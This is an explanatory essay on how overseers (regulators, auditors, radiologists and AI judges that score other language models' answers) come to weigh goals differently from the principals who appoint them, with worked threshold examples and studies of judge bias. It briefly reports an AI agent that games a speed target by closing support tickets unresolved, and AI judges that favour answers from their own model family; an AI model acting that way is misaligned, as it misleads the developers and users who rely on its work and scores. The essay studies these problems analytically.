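# When overseers and evaluators pursue different goals from those who appoint them

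## Principals, overseers and the weights they give to different goals

In delegated oversight, a principal has authority over an activity but cannot watch all of it. It appoints an overseer to check, judge or regulate a third party, the overseen party, on its behalf. Governments appoint regulators this way, shareholders appoint auditors, and companies that build AI systems use one model to score another. Economists and political scientists treat the subject as part of principal-agent theory, the study of what happens when one party acts for another and knows things the other does not. Much of that work concerns overseers who have goals of their own and may rank them differently from the principal.

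### The three parties

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, formally models this arrangement. An agent at the bottom does the productive work, and a supervisor in the middle, who produces nothing, gathers information about that work that the principal at the top cannot see. Tirole's examples include foremen and factory workers, auditors and regulated firms, and a maître d' and his waiters. He argued that the supervisor and the agent can side with each other against the principal, so the middle tier does more than add a second employment relationship to the first.

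Three cases recur below. In the first, the government has relied on Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, to set the prices that private water companies may charge. (Ministers have confirmed that they will abolish Ofwat and merge its work into a single water regulator, according to Zar's *Independent Water Commission final report*.) In the second, a company's owners cannot check the accounts that its managers draw up, so they appoint an auditor to do it. In the third, the developer of a language model has too many of its answers to read, so it uses another model, an AI judge, to score them or pick the better of two.

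### Objectives as weights

Each of these overseers has several goals. A water regulator has to consider bills, investment and clean rivers. An AI judge comparing two answers may find one more accurate and the other easier to follow. A weighted sum is a convenient way to describe how overseers choose. Each option gets a score on every goal, each score is multiplied by that goal's weight, and the option with the highest total is chosen. A weight measures how much a goal counts relative to the others, so only the ratios between weights matter. If the overseer has a goal that the principal does not share, such as a future job with the firm it inspects, the principal's weight on that goal is zero.

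Objective divergence is a difference between the weights the principal would apply and those the overseer does apply, given the same facts.

The weighted sum is a simplification. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that people have several values, which interact in ways that change over time, and that their behaviour may not fit any fixed formula. The weighted sum is still useful because it turns a vague complaint, such as "the regulator is too cautious", into a number.

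Take a safety board that licenses products. It can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a product that turns out to be unsafe costs the principal 4, and blocking one that was safe costs 1. Call the probability that the product is safe, on the evidence, p. Approval then has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − p), and blocking has an expected cost of 1 × p. The principal approves when the first is no larger than the second:

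4 × (1 − p) ≤ p, which means p ≥ 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

This cut-off is the decision threshold. In general, it equals the loss from approving an unsafe product divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from blocking a safe one.

Now suppose the board weighs the two errors 9 to 1. Its threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. For a product with p = 0.85, the principal calculates an expected loss of 0.60 from approval and 0.85 from blocking, and would approve. The board calculates 1.35 from approval and the same 0.85 from blocking, and blocks. They disagree only about products between 0.8 and 0.9, since both block below that range and both approve above it. The board weighs an unsafe approval more than twice as heavily as the principal does, but their thresholds differ by only 0.1. How much this difference matters depends on how many products fall between the thresholds. A board can also be more lenient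 than the principal. If it weighs both errors equally, its threshold is 0.5, and it approves products between 0.5 and 0.8 that the principal would block.

### What looks like divergence and is not

Suppose the principal's file on a product supports a probability of 0.85, and the board blocks the product anyway. Different weights would explain the decision, but so would other things.

| Why the board blocks | Probability the board works from | Threshold it applies | Would the principal block on the evidence available to the board? |
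|---|---|---|---|
| It weighs the errors differently | 0.85 | 0.9 | No |
| It reads the evidence badly | 0.75, where the evidence supports 0.85 | 0.8 | No |
| It makes little effort | 0.70, the average for such products, because nobody opened the file | 0.8 | No |
| It knows more | 0.75, correctly, from tests the principal has not seen | 0.8 | Yes |

Only the first row is objective divergence. The second concerns accuracy, or how well an overseer reads the facts rather than how it weighs them. If the misreadings are random, the board will approve some products it should have stopped as well as stop some it should have approved. A consistent misreading is harder to identify, because a board that always reads 0.9 as 0.8 and applies the principal's own threshold makes exactly the same decisions as an accurate board with a threshold of 0.9. To tell the two apart, the principal would also have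 to ask the board for its probabilities and check them against how the products turned out.

Low effort can make an overseer look either strict or lax. The idle board in the table looks strict because the average product of that kind falls below 0.8. If the average had been 0.82, the same board would have approved everything and looked lax. It is better to treat effort separately from the weights, even though an overseer who values free time has a goal that the principal does not share, because an idle board and a strict one need different remedies.

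The principal appointed the board for what the last row describes. Korinek and Balwit stress that delegation helps only if the agent has enough freedom to use its better knowledge, and that this same freedom causes harm when the agent's goals differ from the principal's. A principal who takes every surprising verdict as a sign of wrong values will end up punishing good work.

AI judges offer unusually direct evidence that evaluators can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently, because a researcher can ask the same judge thousands of separate questions. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model picked an overall winner and separately rated which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. The researchers set aside two judges whose ratings depended heavily on the order of the answers.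 When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, about a home workout, the 19 split 8 to 11 on which answer was better. All 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent rating on insight rated the other more insightful.

Different weights do not explain all the disagreement between judges. Among judges that picked different winners, agreement fell to 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, so they also read the facts differently on some of the attributes that matter most. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of openly available models and found that 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the two answers swapped places, which no weighting of an answer's qualities can explain. They also found that judges favoured answers from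 their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. That result is harder to classify, because the judges could be giving weight to a familiar style or mistaking it for quality.

### Where an overseer's weights come from

An overseer's intrinsic goals are what it cares about, and its induced goals are what its pay, career and reputation reward. The members of the safety board might privately agree that the errors should be weighted 4 to 1. But if newspapers name them whenever an approved product kills someone, and nobody writes about safe products that never reached the shops, they may well behave as if the ratio were 9 to 1.

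Tirole's supervisor has only induced goals, since his satisfaction depends only on his income. Tirole's example is a production engineer who samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. On a flat salary the engineer gains nothing by lying, so the principal gets honest information for the price of his wage. But if the worker secretly rewards him, with money or, as Tirole thought more likely, with something else, the engineer under-reports the faults, because his rewards have changed even though his goals have not. In the extreme version, where the principal observes only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire him.

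The assumption is strong, since it rules out an engineer who simply dislikes shoddy work. Real overseers have both intrinsic and induced goals. A principal can alter an overseer's induced goals by changing the terms of pay, but a mismatch in intrinsic goals usually calls for a different overseer. Korinek and Balwit see this distinction as less sharp than economists usually do. They treat incentives as a workaround for a principal who cannot rewrite the agent's goals, and say that people do sometimes rewrite each other's goals, as parents, managers and military leaders try to do.

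An AI judge has no salary or career to protect, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that artificial agents still diverge from their principals' goals despite having no interests of their own. One source is a specification gap. Nobody can write down the principal's objective completely, so an agent told to quickly resolve support tickets closes them unresolved. In this report's terms, the agent gives speed the weight that belonged to solving the customer's problem. Another source is an information gap, where the agent uses material the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a vendor's own web page. This gives the agent bad information but doesn't change the weights it gives to its goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) replaces the economist's divergent interests with divergent dispositions, which an AI system may have inherited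 or developed. In an overseer, these have much the same effect. A judge trained into favoring long answers will score as if length were a goal, whether or not it can be said to care about length.

### Independence

The board's weights matter because the board is independent, which here means that the principal cannot dictate individual decisions or readily reverse them. If the principal could inspect every file and overrule the board at will, the weights would hardly matter, and having a board would save no work. The Court of Justice of the European Union has drawn the same line for energy regulators. A government may give the regulator its view of the public interest, but that view cannot bind the regulator or count as an instruction.

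A regulator's formal independence is a poor guide to how independent it is in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index of formal independence built from legal provisions on how long the head serves, who can dismiss them, who can overturn decisions and where the budget comes from. It compares this index with a measure of de facto independence from politicians, based on factors such as the frequency of contacts and the partisanship of appointments. Across 16 European regulators, the two had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship. Germany's financial regulator appeared more independent than its statute suggested, and Sweden's less. Sixteen cases are too few to settle much, but they are reason enough not to infer a regulator's freedom from its founding law. The paper also argues that independence includes freedom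 from the regulated firms, which formal guarantees against politicians do not secure.

Principals who cannot intervene in individual decisions usually have other ways to influence overseers. According to the OECD, the executive has limited involvement in most regulators' individual cases, but their budget appropriations tend to be annual. Power over money and jobs turns the principal's wishes into induced goals for the overseer. In March 2025, President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator. He alleged no misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he was entitled to fire them. The ruling does not address rewriting commissioners' decisions, but a commissioner who wants to stay in office now has a reason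 to adopt the weights the President gives to different goals.

On the same day, however, the Court upheld the law under which a President needs a stated cause to remove governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the vote was 5–4. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses that the ruling was narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

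Independence is different from divergence, because an independent board may share the principal's weights exactly. A board with quite different weights may also be supervised so closely that it gets few chances to act on them.

### Which principal?

The discussion so far has taken the principal's weights as given, but in practice it can be hard to say whose weights they are. The FTC case depended on this question. A 1935 precedent had described the commissioners as answerable "only to the people of the United States". The 2026 majority replied that officers who escape the President's control often end up serving Congress instead, and that the people exercise their control through the President. A commissioner could be faithful to the statute but at odds with the White House, and whether that counts as divergence depends on which of the two is the benchmark.

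English water regulation shows what happens when a written mandate lists goals without enough guidance on how to weigh them. The Independent Water Commission, an inquiry that reported in July 2025, heard that official plans and strategies gave too little guidance on trade-offs between priorities. In *Speech on the Independent Water Commission final report*, its chair, Sir Jon Cunliffe, said that listing objectives is relatively easy, but that balancing them is much harder and is the government's job. He added that for much of the previous 20 years Ofwat had been encouraged to regulate lightly and keep bills down. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, quotes the Commission's belief that pressure on bills, from both the government and the regulator, "played an important role in what can now be seen as underinvestment".

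Ofwat's weights hardly diverged from what ministers seem to have wanted at the time, but if the Commission is right, they did diverge from the public's longer-run interest in sound pipes and clean rivers.

The principal can also change while the overseer stays. Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, notes that governments sometimes insulate an agency so that their successors cannot undo a policy. An overseer that keeps pursuing the goals of the government that created it will then, by design, diverge from the current government.

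Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, including everyone it affects. They imagine a man who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, then learns that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, he specified his goal too narrowly and direct alignment has failed. If he doesn't mind and keeps using the model, the same behaviour is what he wants, and social alignment has failed. An AI judge that gives high marks to answers that keep users talking may likewise be faithful to its developer's goals while serving the public badly.

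The social benchmark is hard to define because a public does not have one set of weights. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method short of dictatorship will always combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. They settle for a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which people broadly agree. Suppose that citizens' own ratios for the safety board's two errors range from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1. All of them would license a product that is 95% likely to be safe and block one that is 70% likely to be safe, but they would disagree about one at 85%. A board that blocks the 85% product diverges from a government that weighs the errors 4 to 1, but it does not contradict anything on which the public agrees.

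## Estimating what a human or institutional overseer values

Nobody can tell from an overseer's mandate how much weight the overseer gives each goal, and if asked directly, the overseer may say whatever the principal wants to hear. Economists therefore tend to estimate these weights from the overseer's decisions. They state the principal's weights, collect the overseer's decisions and the evidence it had at the time, infer the weights that would explain those decisions, and test whether something else explains them equally well.

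### From decisions to weights

The principal's weights should be estimated first because they are easy to revise in hindsight. A minister who has just faced questions about a dangerous product may sincerely believe that she always wanted a strict safety board. One way to record her weights beforehand is to show her imaginary files, each with a stated probability that the product is safe, and ask which products she would license. If she starts licensing at 0.8, she gives licensing a dangerous product four times the weight of rejecting a safe one. If her colleagues start at 0.75 or 0.85, the benchmark is a range, and only an overseer outside it clearly diverges.

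The second step requires the evidence that was available on the day of the decision. A licensed product that later hurts someone does not prove that the board was lax, because even with a threshold of 0.9, about one in ten of the products that barely meet it will turn out to be unsafe. How the files reached the overseer also matters. If the chair gives one member the most doubtful files, that member will block more products than her colleagues even if they all have the same weights. If firms learn that the board is strict and stop submitting weak products, its approval rate will rise without any change in its weights.

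The third step uses the licensing formula in reverse, to infer an overseer's weights from its approval threshold. An overseer who approves products when their probability of being safe exceeds t treats an unsafe approval as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a blocked safe product, so a threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of 9 to 1. At high thresholds, a small error in t produces a large error in this ratio. If the records show only that the board blocks at 0.88 and approves at 0.91, the ratio could be anywhere between 7.3 and 10.1. Almost any board would treat products at 0.5 or 0.99 the same way, so those decisions hardly help, and a few hundred close calls are more informative than thousands of easy ones.

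Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, because a board that shares the principal's weights but always reads a 0.9 probability of safety as 0.8 can be mistaken for an accurate board with weights of 9 to 1. Product outcomes alone can't distinguish them. The products each board only just approves are 90% likely to be safe, so about 10 in 100 will fail under either board. But the accurate board expected 10 failures, while the other expected 20.

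The principal can therefore compare the board's stated probabilities with the results and show it the comparison. A board that had been misreading the evidence should start approving more, while a board with stricter weights has no reason to change. The test works only if the stated probabilities are honest. A strict board that wants to seem faithful can write 0.79 on a file it privately puts at 0.85, and its records will look like those of a board that misreads the evidence. If its stated probabilities stay too low after several rounds of feedback, honest misreading becomes harder to believe.

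### Separating weights from skill

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied a related problem, in which some people read the evidence with more noise than others. Their final sample covered 4.66 million cases and 3,199 radiologists, who checked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA). A radiologist deciding whether to clear a patient is in much the same position as a board deciding whether to license a product, since either can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm.

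The design relies on X-rays usually going to whichever radiologist is on call, so radiologists at the same site and time of day should see similar patients on average. Chan and colleagues checked this using 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders. They found small imbalances across all 104 VHA sites and negligible ones in 44 sites where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists. Their main results held in both samples.

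Radiologists nonetheless made quite different decisions. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The researchers counted a miss when a patient went home undiagnosed and received a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days. They could not count false alarms directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia.

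We can learn a good deal about skill from misses alone. Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia. Ann diagnoses 90 patients and misses 10 real cases. Beth diagnoses 120 and misses 5. Beth may read X-rays exactly as well as Ann and simply be more cautious. Carol also diagnoses 120 but misses 15, so she must be reading the X-rays less accurately than Ann. Caution can't explain the difference, because if Ann were more cautious, she would still diagnose the same 90 patients along with some others, and so could not miss more cases than she does now.

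The real radiologists looked more like Carol than Beth. If they had all been equally skilled, each additional 100 diagnoses would have reduced misses by between 0 and 100. Instead, Chan and colleagues estimated that misses rose by about 29. An observer who took a high diagnosis rate as a sign of caution would have been badly wrong about many of these radiologists.

Estimating the weights themselves took stronger assumptions. In the researchers' model, each patient has an underlying level of illness that follows a bell curve, and those above a cut-off have pneumonia. Each radiologist sees that level with some noise, and her skill is the correlation between what she sees and the true level. She counts an unnecessary diagnosis as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of β, and she chooses the cut-off for diagnosis that minimises her expected loss. The researchers then calculate which combination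 of skill and β would produce each radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates.

The average β was 6.71. By the licensing formula, a radiologist with this β clears a patient only when the probability that she is free of pneumonia exceeds 6.71/7.71, or 0.87. β ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which moves that threshold only from 0.85 to 0.89. Skill, measured as a correlation, varied more noticeably, from 0.76 to 0.93. Giving every simulated radiologist the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same weights reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates.

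Skill also affects where a sensible person sets the threshold for treatment. Because a miss is nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist who knows she reads scans less accurately than her colleagues is usually right to treat more of the doubtful patients. Her lower threshold looks like a stronger aversion to misses, but she may weigh misses and false alarms just as her colleagues do.

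The ranking of skill is the more secure result because it assumes little beyond radiologists seeing comparable patients. The estimate of the average weight has a standard error of 1.69, so weights of 4 to 1 or 10 to 1 are hard to rule out. That estimate also depends on the bell curve and on radiologists knowing their own skill. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish a radiologist who misjudges her own accuracy from one with unusual weights. What they call skill may also partly be effort, since the more accurate radiologists spent longer on their reports.

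The study does not show whether radiologists are too cautious for the health system that employs them. To evaluate policies, the researchers set the principal's weight at 6.71, the radiologists' own average, and so assumed that the two do not diverge on average. With that weight, imposing a single diagnostic threshold on everyone made outcomes worse, while combining the readings of two radiologists closed up to 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis. The policies' ranking reverses if the principal's weights are far from the radiologists'. If the principal did not mind missed pneumonia at all, the best policy would be to diagnose nobody, and better training would have no value.

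Separating skill from strictness is easier when the truth is known for every case. Signal detection analysis, a standard tool in psychology, gives each examiner one score for accuracy in telling two conditions apart and another for readiness to call something positive. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* applied it to six examiners who classified growths in a salivary gland as benign or malignant. The two with the lowest accuracy scores, 0.97 and 0.83 against 2.52 for the best, were also the only two who leaned towards calling a growth malignant. Six people are too few to generalise from, but the pattern resembles the one among radiologists. The readiness score doesn't measure only an examiner's weights, because an examiner who believes that cancer is common will also call more growths malignant.

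### A drug regulator's tolerance for false approvals

An institution's published standard can sometimes stand in for a record of its decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires that an ineffective drug have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compares this rate with the one that would minimise expected harm to patients. The harm-minimising rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the FDA's standard look far too strict, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it look somewhat too lenient.

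An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the calculation. They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, which they valued at 0.07 using national figures for harm from medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works leaves each patient with the disease. They estimated its severity by adding deaths to the years people lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and dividing by the number who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They assumed that half of the drugs tested work, and chose the trial's size and pass mark together. Their total included harm to trial participants and harm from delaying a good drug.

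At the best pass mark, the licensing formula applies again, and the regulator should approve a drug once the probability that it works exceeds 0.07 divided by 0.07 plus the disease's severity. This threshold is about 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer, so a single pass rate for all diseases can't match both. Of the 25 leading causes of death that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined, 20 warranted a more lenient standard than 2.5%, including cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6%. The other five, including diabetes and breast cancer, warranted a stricter one.

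The calculation also works backwards, from a standard to the weights that would justify it. The 2.5% figure alone doesn't determine those weights, because they also depend on the trial's power, which is its chance of passing a drug that works. At 90% power, the 2.5% standard suits someone who considers a false approval about three times as bad as a false rejection. At 85% power the ratio is about 4 to 1, and at 95% it is less than 2 to 1.

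Beliefs about drugs matter just as much. If only a quarter of the drugs in these trials work, rather than half, the standard with 90% power suits someone who weighs the two errors equally. A regulator who is pessimistic about the industry's drugs and one who strongly dislikes false approvals could therefore choose the same rule. In the other direction, Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs work, the best rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%.

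The principal's weights in this comparison come from average health losses across the US population, which is only one reasonable reading of what the public wants. Dying patients may worry less about side effects than the average suggests. The researchers proposed that the FDA set up a board of patient representatives to estimate these losses itself. They also used the same side-effect weight, 0.07, for every drug, although some cancer treatments are very harsh. If side effects from a pancreatic cancer drug were ten times as harmful, the two errors would count about equally, and most of the case for a lenient standard would disappear.

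These doubts do not undermine the claim that one rate cannot suit every disease, which depends only on diseases differing greatly in severity. The claim that the FDA is ten times too strict for a particular cancer is much weaker. It also concerns a convention rather than the FDA's actual decisions, so it would not account for any leniency officials show in individual cases.

### The Federal Reserve's goals in its own words

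Economists have often tried to infer central banks' goals from the interest rates the banks set. This requires a model of the whole economy, because a small rise in rates could come from a committee that cares little about inflation, or from one that cares a lot and thinks small rises are effective. Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, add that a committee cannot always set the rate it wants. From 2008 to 2015, for example, the Federal Reserve's rate was at its lower limit of roughly zero.

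Shapiro and Wilson studied the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They assumed that members sound more negative the further the economy is from where they want it. They measured how negative each speaker's language was at each meeting between 2000 and 2011, adjusted for some speakers always being gloomier than others, and related the result to the staff's forecasts and the stock market.

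The mathematics is simple for inflation. Suppose that the Committee's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between inflation, π, and its target, π*:

(π − π*)² = π² − 2π*π + π*².

A regression estimates how much negativity changes with π² and with π. The target is minus the coefficient on π, divided by twice the coefficient on π². If the coefficient on π² were 2 and the coefficient on π were −6, the target would be 6/4, or 1.5%. The units of negativity cancel out.

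The estimated inflation target was about 1.5%. Most outsiders at the time believed it was 2%, a figure the Committee officially adopted only in 2012. The half-point difference matters because the transcripts show members worrying about misses of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

The estimate is unusually well validated for an attempt to measure an institution's goals. The researchers searched the transcripts for members who stated a preferred inflation rate, and for most of the period most of them said 1.5%. When the researchers separately analysed the tone of members who had named 1.5% and members who had named 2%, they recovered roughly the right target for each group. A simple interest-rate rule also fitted the Committee's actual decisions better with a target of 1.5%. For 2012 to 2019, the same method applied to meeting minutes gave 2%, matching the announced target.

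The second finding is harder to interpret. Members' tone responded strongly to economic growth and share prices, but only weakly to current slack (unused capacity, such as unemployment). Members may have cared about growth and markets for their own sake, or they may have cared about future unemployment and treated growth and share prices as early signs of it. Shapiro and Wilson do not firmly choose between these readings, but growth still mattered more than slack when they used longer-range forecasts, which slightly favours the first.

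Unlike the drug study, this one assumes nothing about the principal's weights. That makes its estimate of the Committee's goals more credible, but leaves open whether those goals differ from those of Congress. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment but gave no number for either. If Congress wanted 2% inflation, the Committee was too strict, and if it wanted 1%, the Committee was too lax. The Committee's weak response to slack would look like neglect of the employment mandate on the first reading of the evidence and like sensible forecasting on the second.

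The approach also requires members to speak candidly. If they know that a hostile audience will soon read their words, they may choose their tone for effect, and negativity would then measure something other than dissatisfaction.

### Cheaper measures

Few principals have millions of comparable cases or decades of transcripts. They usually rely on rougher signs of an overseer's leanings, and often need them before the overseer has made any decisions.

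Researchers usually estimate committee members' preferences from voting records. When members split, their votes show who wanted the stricter option, and repeated splits allow a researcher to rank them. But members can vote only on the options proposed, and a member may support the chair for the sake of unity. Baerg and Lowe (2018), in *A Textual Taylor Rule*, note that scholars often use votes to estimate central bankers' preferences even though consensus voting is common. Members of a committee with a long run of unanimous decisions may still weigh their goals very differently. Baerg and Lowe instead used members' words from the years before the financial crisis to place them on a common scale. The scale compares members only with one another, so it can show that one is stricter than the rest but not whether any is stricter than the principal.

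Party registration is easy to collect where the records are public, and it covers thousands of officials who never cast a recorded vote. A study of American procurement officers, discussed later, relies on it. Registration can show that an official belongs to a different party from the President, but not how she weighs cost against delay on a contract or whether her politics affect that choice. Two members of the same party may differ more on a technical question than two members of opposing parties, so registration is better for estimating averages over large groups than for judging one appointee.

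In expert surveys, researchers ask academics, journalists or former officials to place an agency on a scale, for example from lenient to strict. This is sometimes the only way to compare agencies that do very different work. But the respondents have mostly seen the same decisions as everyone else. If a board blocks many products because it misreads the evidence, they are likely to call it strict. Averaging more opinions reduces the effect of random disagreement between experts but doesn't correct any misunderstanding they share.

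A public track record is especially useful to a principal choosing between candidates because it is available before the appointment. Evans, Levine and colleagues (2011), in *Delegation to Independent Regulators and the Ratchet Effect*, define a regulator's type as the weight it puts on the industry's profits, and argue that outsiders can often see this weight in advance. Their example is Tom Winsor, whom the British government chose as rail regulator in 1999. He had a pro-consumer record from his time as chief legal adviser to an earlier regulator, and a newspaper described him as "hawkish" when the government named him. Before taking office, he made announcements about a coming price review, and shares in Railtrack, which owned the tracks, fell by 35 pence even though the company had just reported record profits.

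Investors clearly expected Winsor to be tough, but the fall doesn't reveal how much weight he gave to profits, because it reflects both his own leanings and whatever the announcements told investors about the review. It also doesn't show that his aims differed from the government's. According to the same newspaper, the deputy prime minister had picked him to toughen up regulation, so his record may have shown how closely the two agreed. A track record is also less informative when the new job has different incentives. A lawyer whom a regulator paid to argue for consumers may behave differently when he makes the decisions himself.

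A principal can combine these measures, but their agreement is less reassuring when they draw on the same evidence. For example, experts who have read about a candidate's record will tend to judge the candidate consistently with it.

| Method | Data needed | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold inferred from decisions | Close cases, with the evidence available at the time | Mistaking a consistent misreading for different weights |
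| Comparison of overseers with similar cases, as in Chan and colleagues | Near-random assignment of cases, and later outcomes | Mistaking wrong beliefs about one's own skill for different weights |
| Published standard against a harm-minimising one, as in Isakov and colleagues | Costs of each error, and the share of good cases | Mistaking pessimism about the cases for strictness |
| Tone of deliberations, as in Shapiro and Wilson | Candid transcripts and forecasts from the time | Mistaking a warning sign for a goal |
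| Voting record | Split votes on comparable questions | Taking unanimity for agreement |
| Party registration | Public records matched to officials | Reading technical priorities into party labels |
| Expert survey | Informed respondents and a common scale | Repeating a shared but mistaken reputation |
| Public track record | Earlier decisions or advocacy | Attributing a former employer's goals to the candidate |

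## Estimating what an AI evaluator values

Developers give an AI judge a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and use its scores or choices to train new models, rank existing ones and check product quality. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes AI judges as the most practical source of feedback where there is little ground truth to check answers against. AI judges are also cheap. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

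AI judges are easier to study than radiologists or rate-setting committees. A researcher can give an AI judge the same case many times, change one detail at a time, and ask about the facts separately from the verdict. This makes it easier to tell whether the judge misread the case or weighed the considerations differently.

### Measuring a judge's weights

JudgeProfile, the method that Cao and colleagues developed, relies on these separate questions. It has four steps:

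1. The researcher shows the judge a question with two answers, A and B, and asks which has more of a single attribute, such as detail. The researcher then asks again with the answers in the opposite order. If the judge names A both times, the reading is +1. If it names B both times, the reading is −1. Any other result counts as 0.
2. In a separate query, the researcher asks which answer is better overall.
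3. After many pairs, the researcher fits a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes with two possible values, to predict the overall verdicts from the attribute readings. This gives one weight for each attribute.
4. The researcher fits the same kind of model to the principal's own choices, using the same attribute readings, and compares the two sets of weights.

In the fitted model, the judge picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the weighted sum of the readings plus a constant for any general tendency to pick A.

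Suppose only correctness and detail matter, and the constant is zero. The principal gives correctness a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 0.5, while the judge gives them 1 and 1.5. Answer A is more correct and B is more detailed, so the reading is +1 for correctness and −1 for detail:

Principal: s = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probability of picking A is 0.82.

Judge: s = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the probability of picking A is 0.38.

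The principal usually picks A and the judge usually picks B, although they agree on how correct and detailed each answer is. If A were both more correct and more detailed, s would be 2.5 for both of them, and both would pick A with probability 0.92. The difference in their weights therefore shows only in pairs where one answer is more correct and the other is more detailed.

A judge that shared the principal's weights could also choose B if it mistakenly read A as the less correct answer. Its s would be −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, and it would pick A with probability 0.08. Its verdict would look like the other judge's, but its answer to the separate question about correctness would show the mistake.

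Increasing all the weights by the same factor makes choices follow the attributes more closely. Doubling both of the principal's weights, for example, would raise the probability of picking A from 0.82 to 0.95 without changing how correctness trades off against detail. Cao and colleagues therefore divide each judge's weights by their average size before comparing how widely judges differ on an attribute. In the example, both sets of weights have an average size of 1.25, so they differ only in the trade-off.

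### How much judges' weights differ

Cao and colleagues drew their pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Asking every judge about every attribute in both orders took 182.7 million queries. Among the 19 judges in their main comparison, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute readings when they picked the same winner and 85.9% when they picked different winners.

Each judge's weights were stable. When the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data, reliabilities ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 would be perfect. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. Estimation error explains little of this gap, because simulated judges with identical true weights had an average correlation of 0.944. The differences remained when the researchers fitted every judge's verdicts to the majority's readings, which lowered the average correlation slightly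 to 0.575. All 19 judges gave correctness a positive weight in that analysis, but Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy.

Seven human raters showed a similar pattern in a small test on 21 pairs of answers that had divided the AI judges. They agreed on which answer was better 57.6% of the time, and on selected attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers chose these pairs for their clear differences, so the figures don't indicate how often human disagreements follow this pattern.

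The evidence that judges weigh attributes differently is strong, but it is less clear how much of their disagreement this explains. Judges largely agree on attributes they read consistently, but many of their readings are inconsistent. The 85.9% figure covers only readings where each judge's answer was the same in both orders, which made up about 22% of all possible readings when two judges picked different winners. When the researchers used each judge's first reading without checking the other order, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% agreement on overall winners.

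In another test, the researchers predicted each judge's verdicts using another judge's weights or readings. Predictions were right 82.2% of the time with the judge's own weights and readings, 79.9% with borrowed weights, and 73.9% with borrowed readings. The researchers warn that the two substitutions are not equally large, so the drops do not measure how much each factor contributes. The drops still give a principal good reason to keep checking accuracy. So does the low agreement on final-answer correctness between judges with different winners (66.0%), although that figure rests on only about a tenth of the possible readings.

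### Moving a judge towards the principal's weights

After fitting weights to the principal's choices, the researcher can use them in place of the judge's own, a method called reweighting. The judge still reads the attributes, but the researcher ignores its overall verdict and calculates a new one. In the two-attribute case, reweighting would apply the weights 2 and 0.5 to the judge's readings and pick A.

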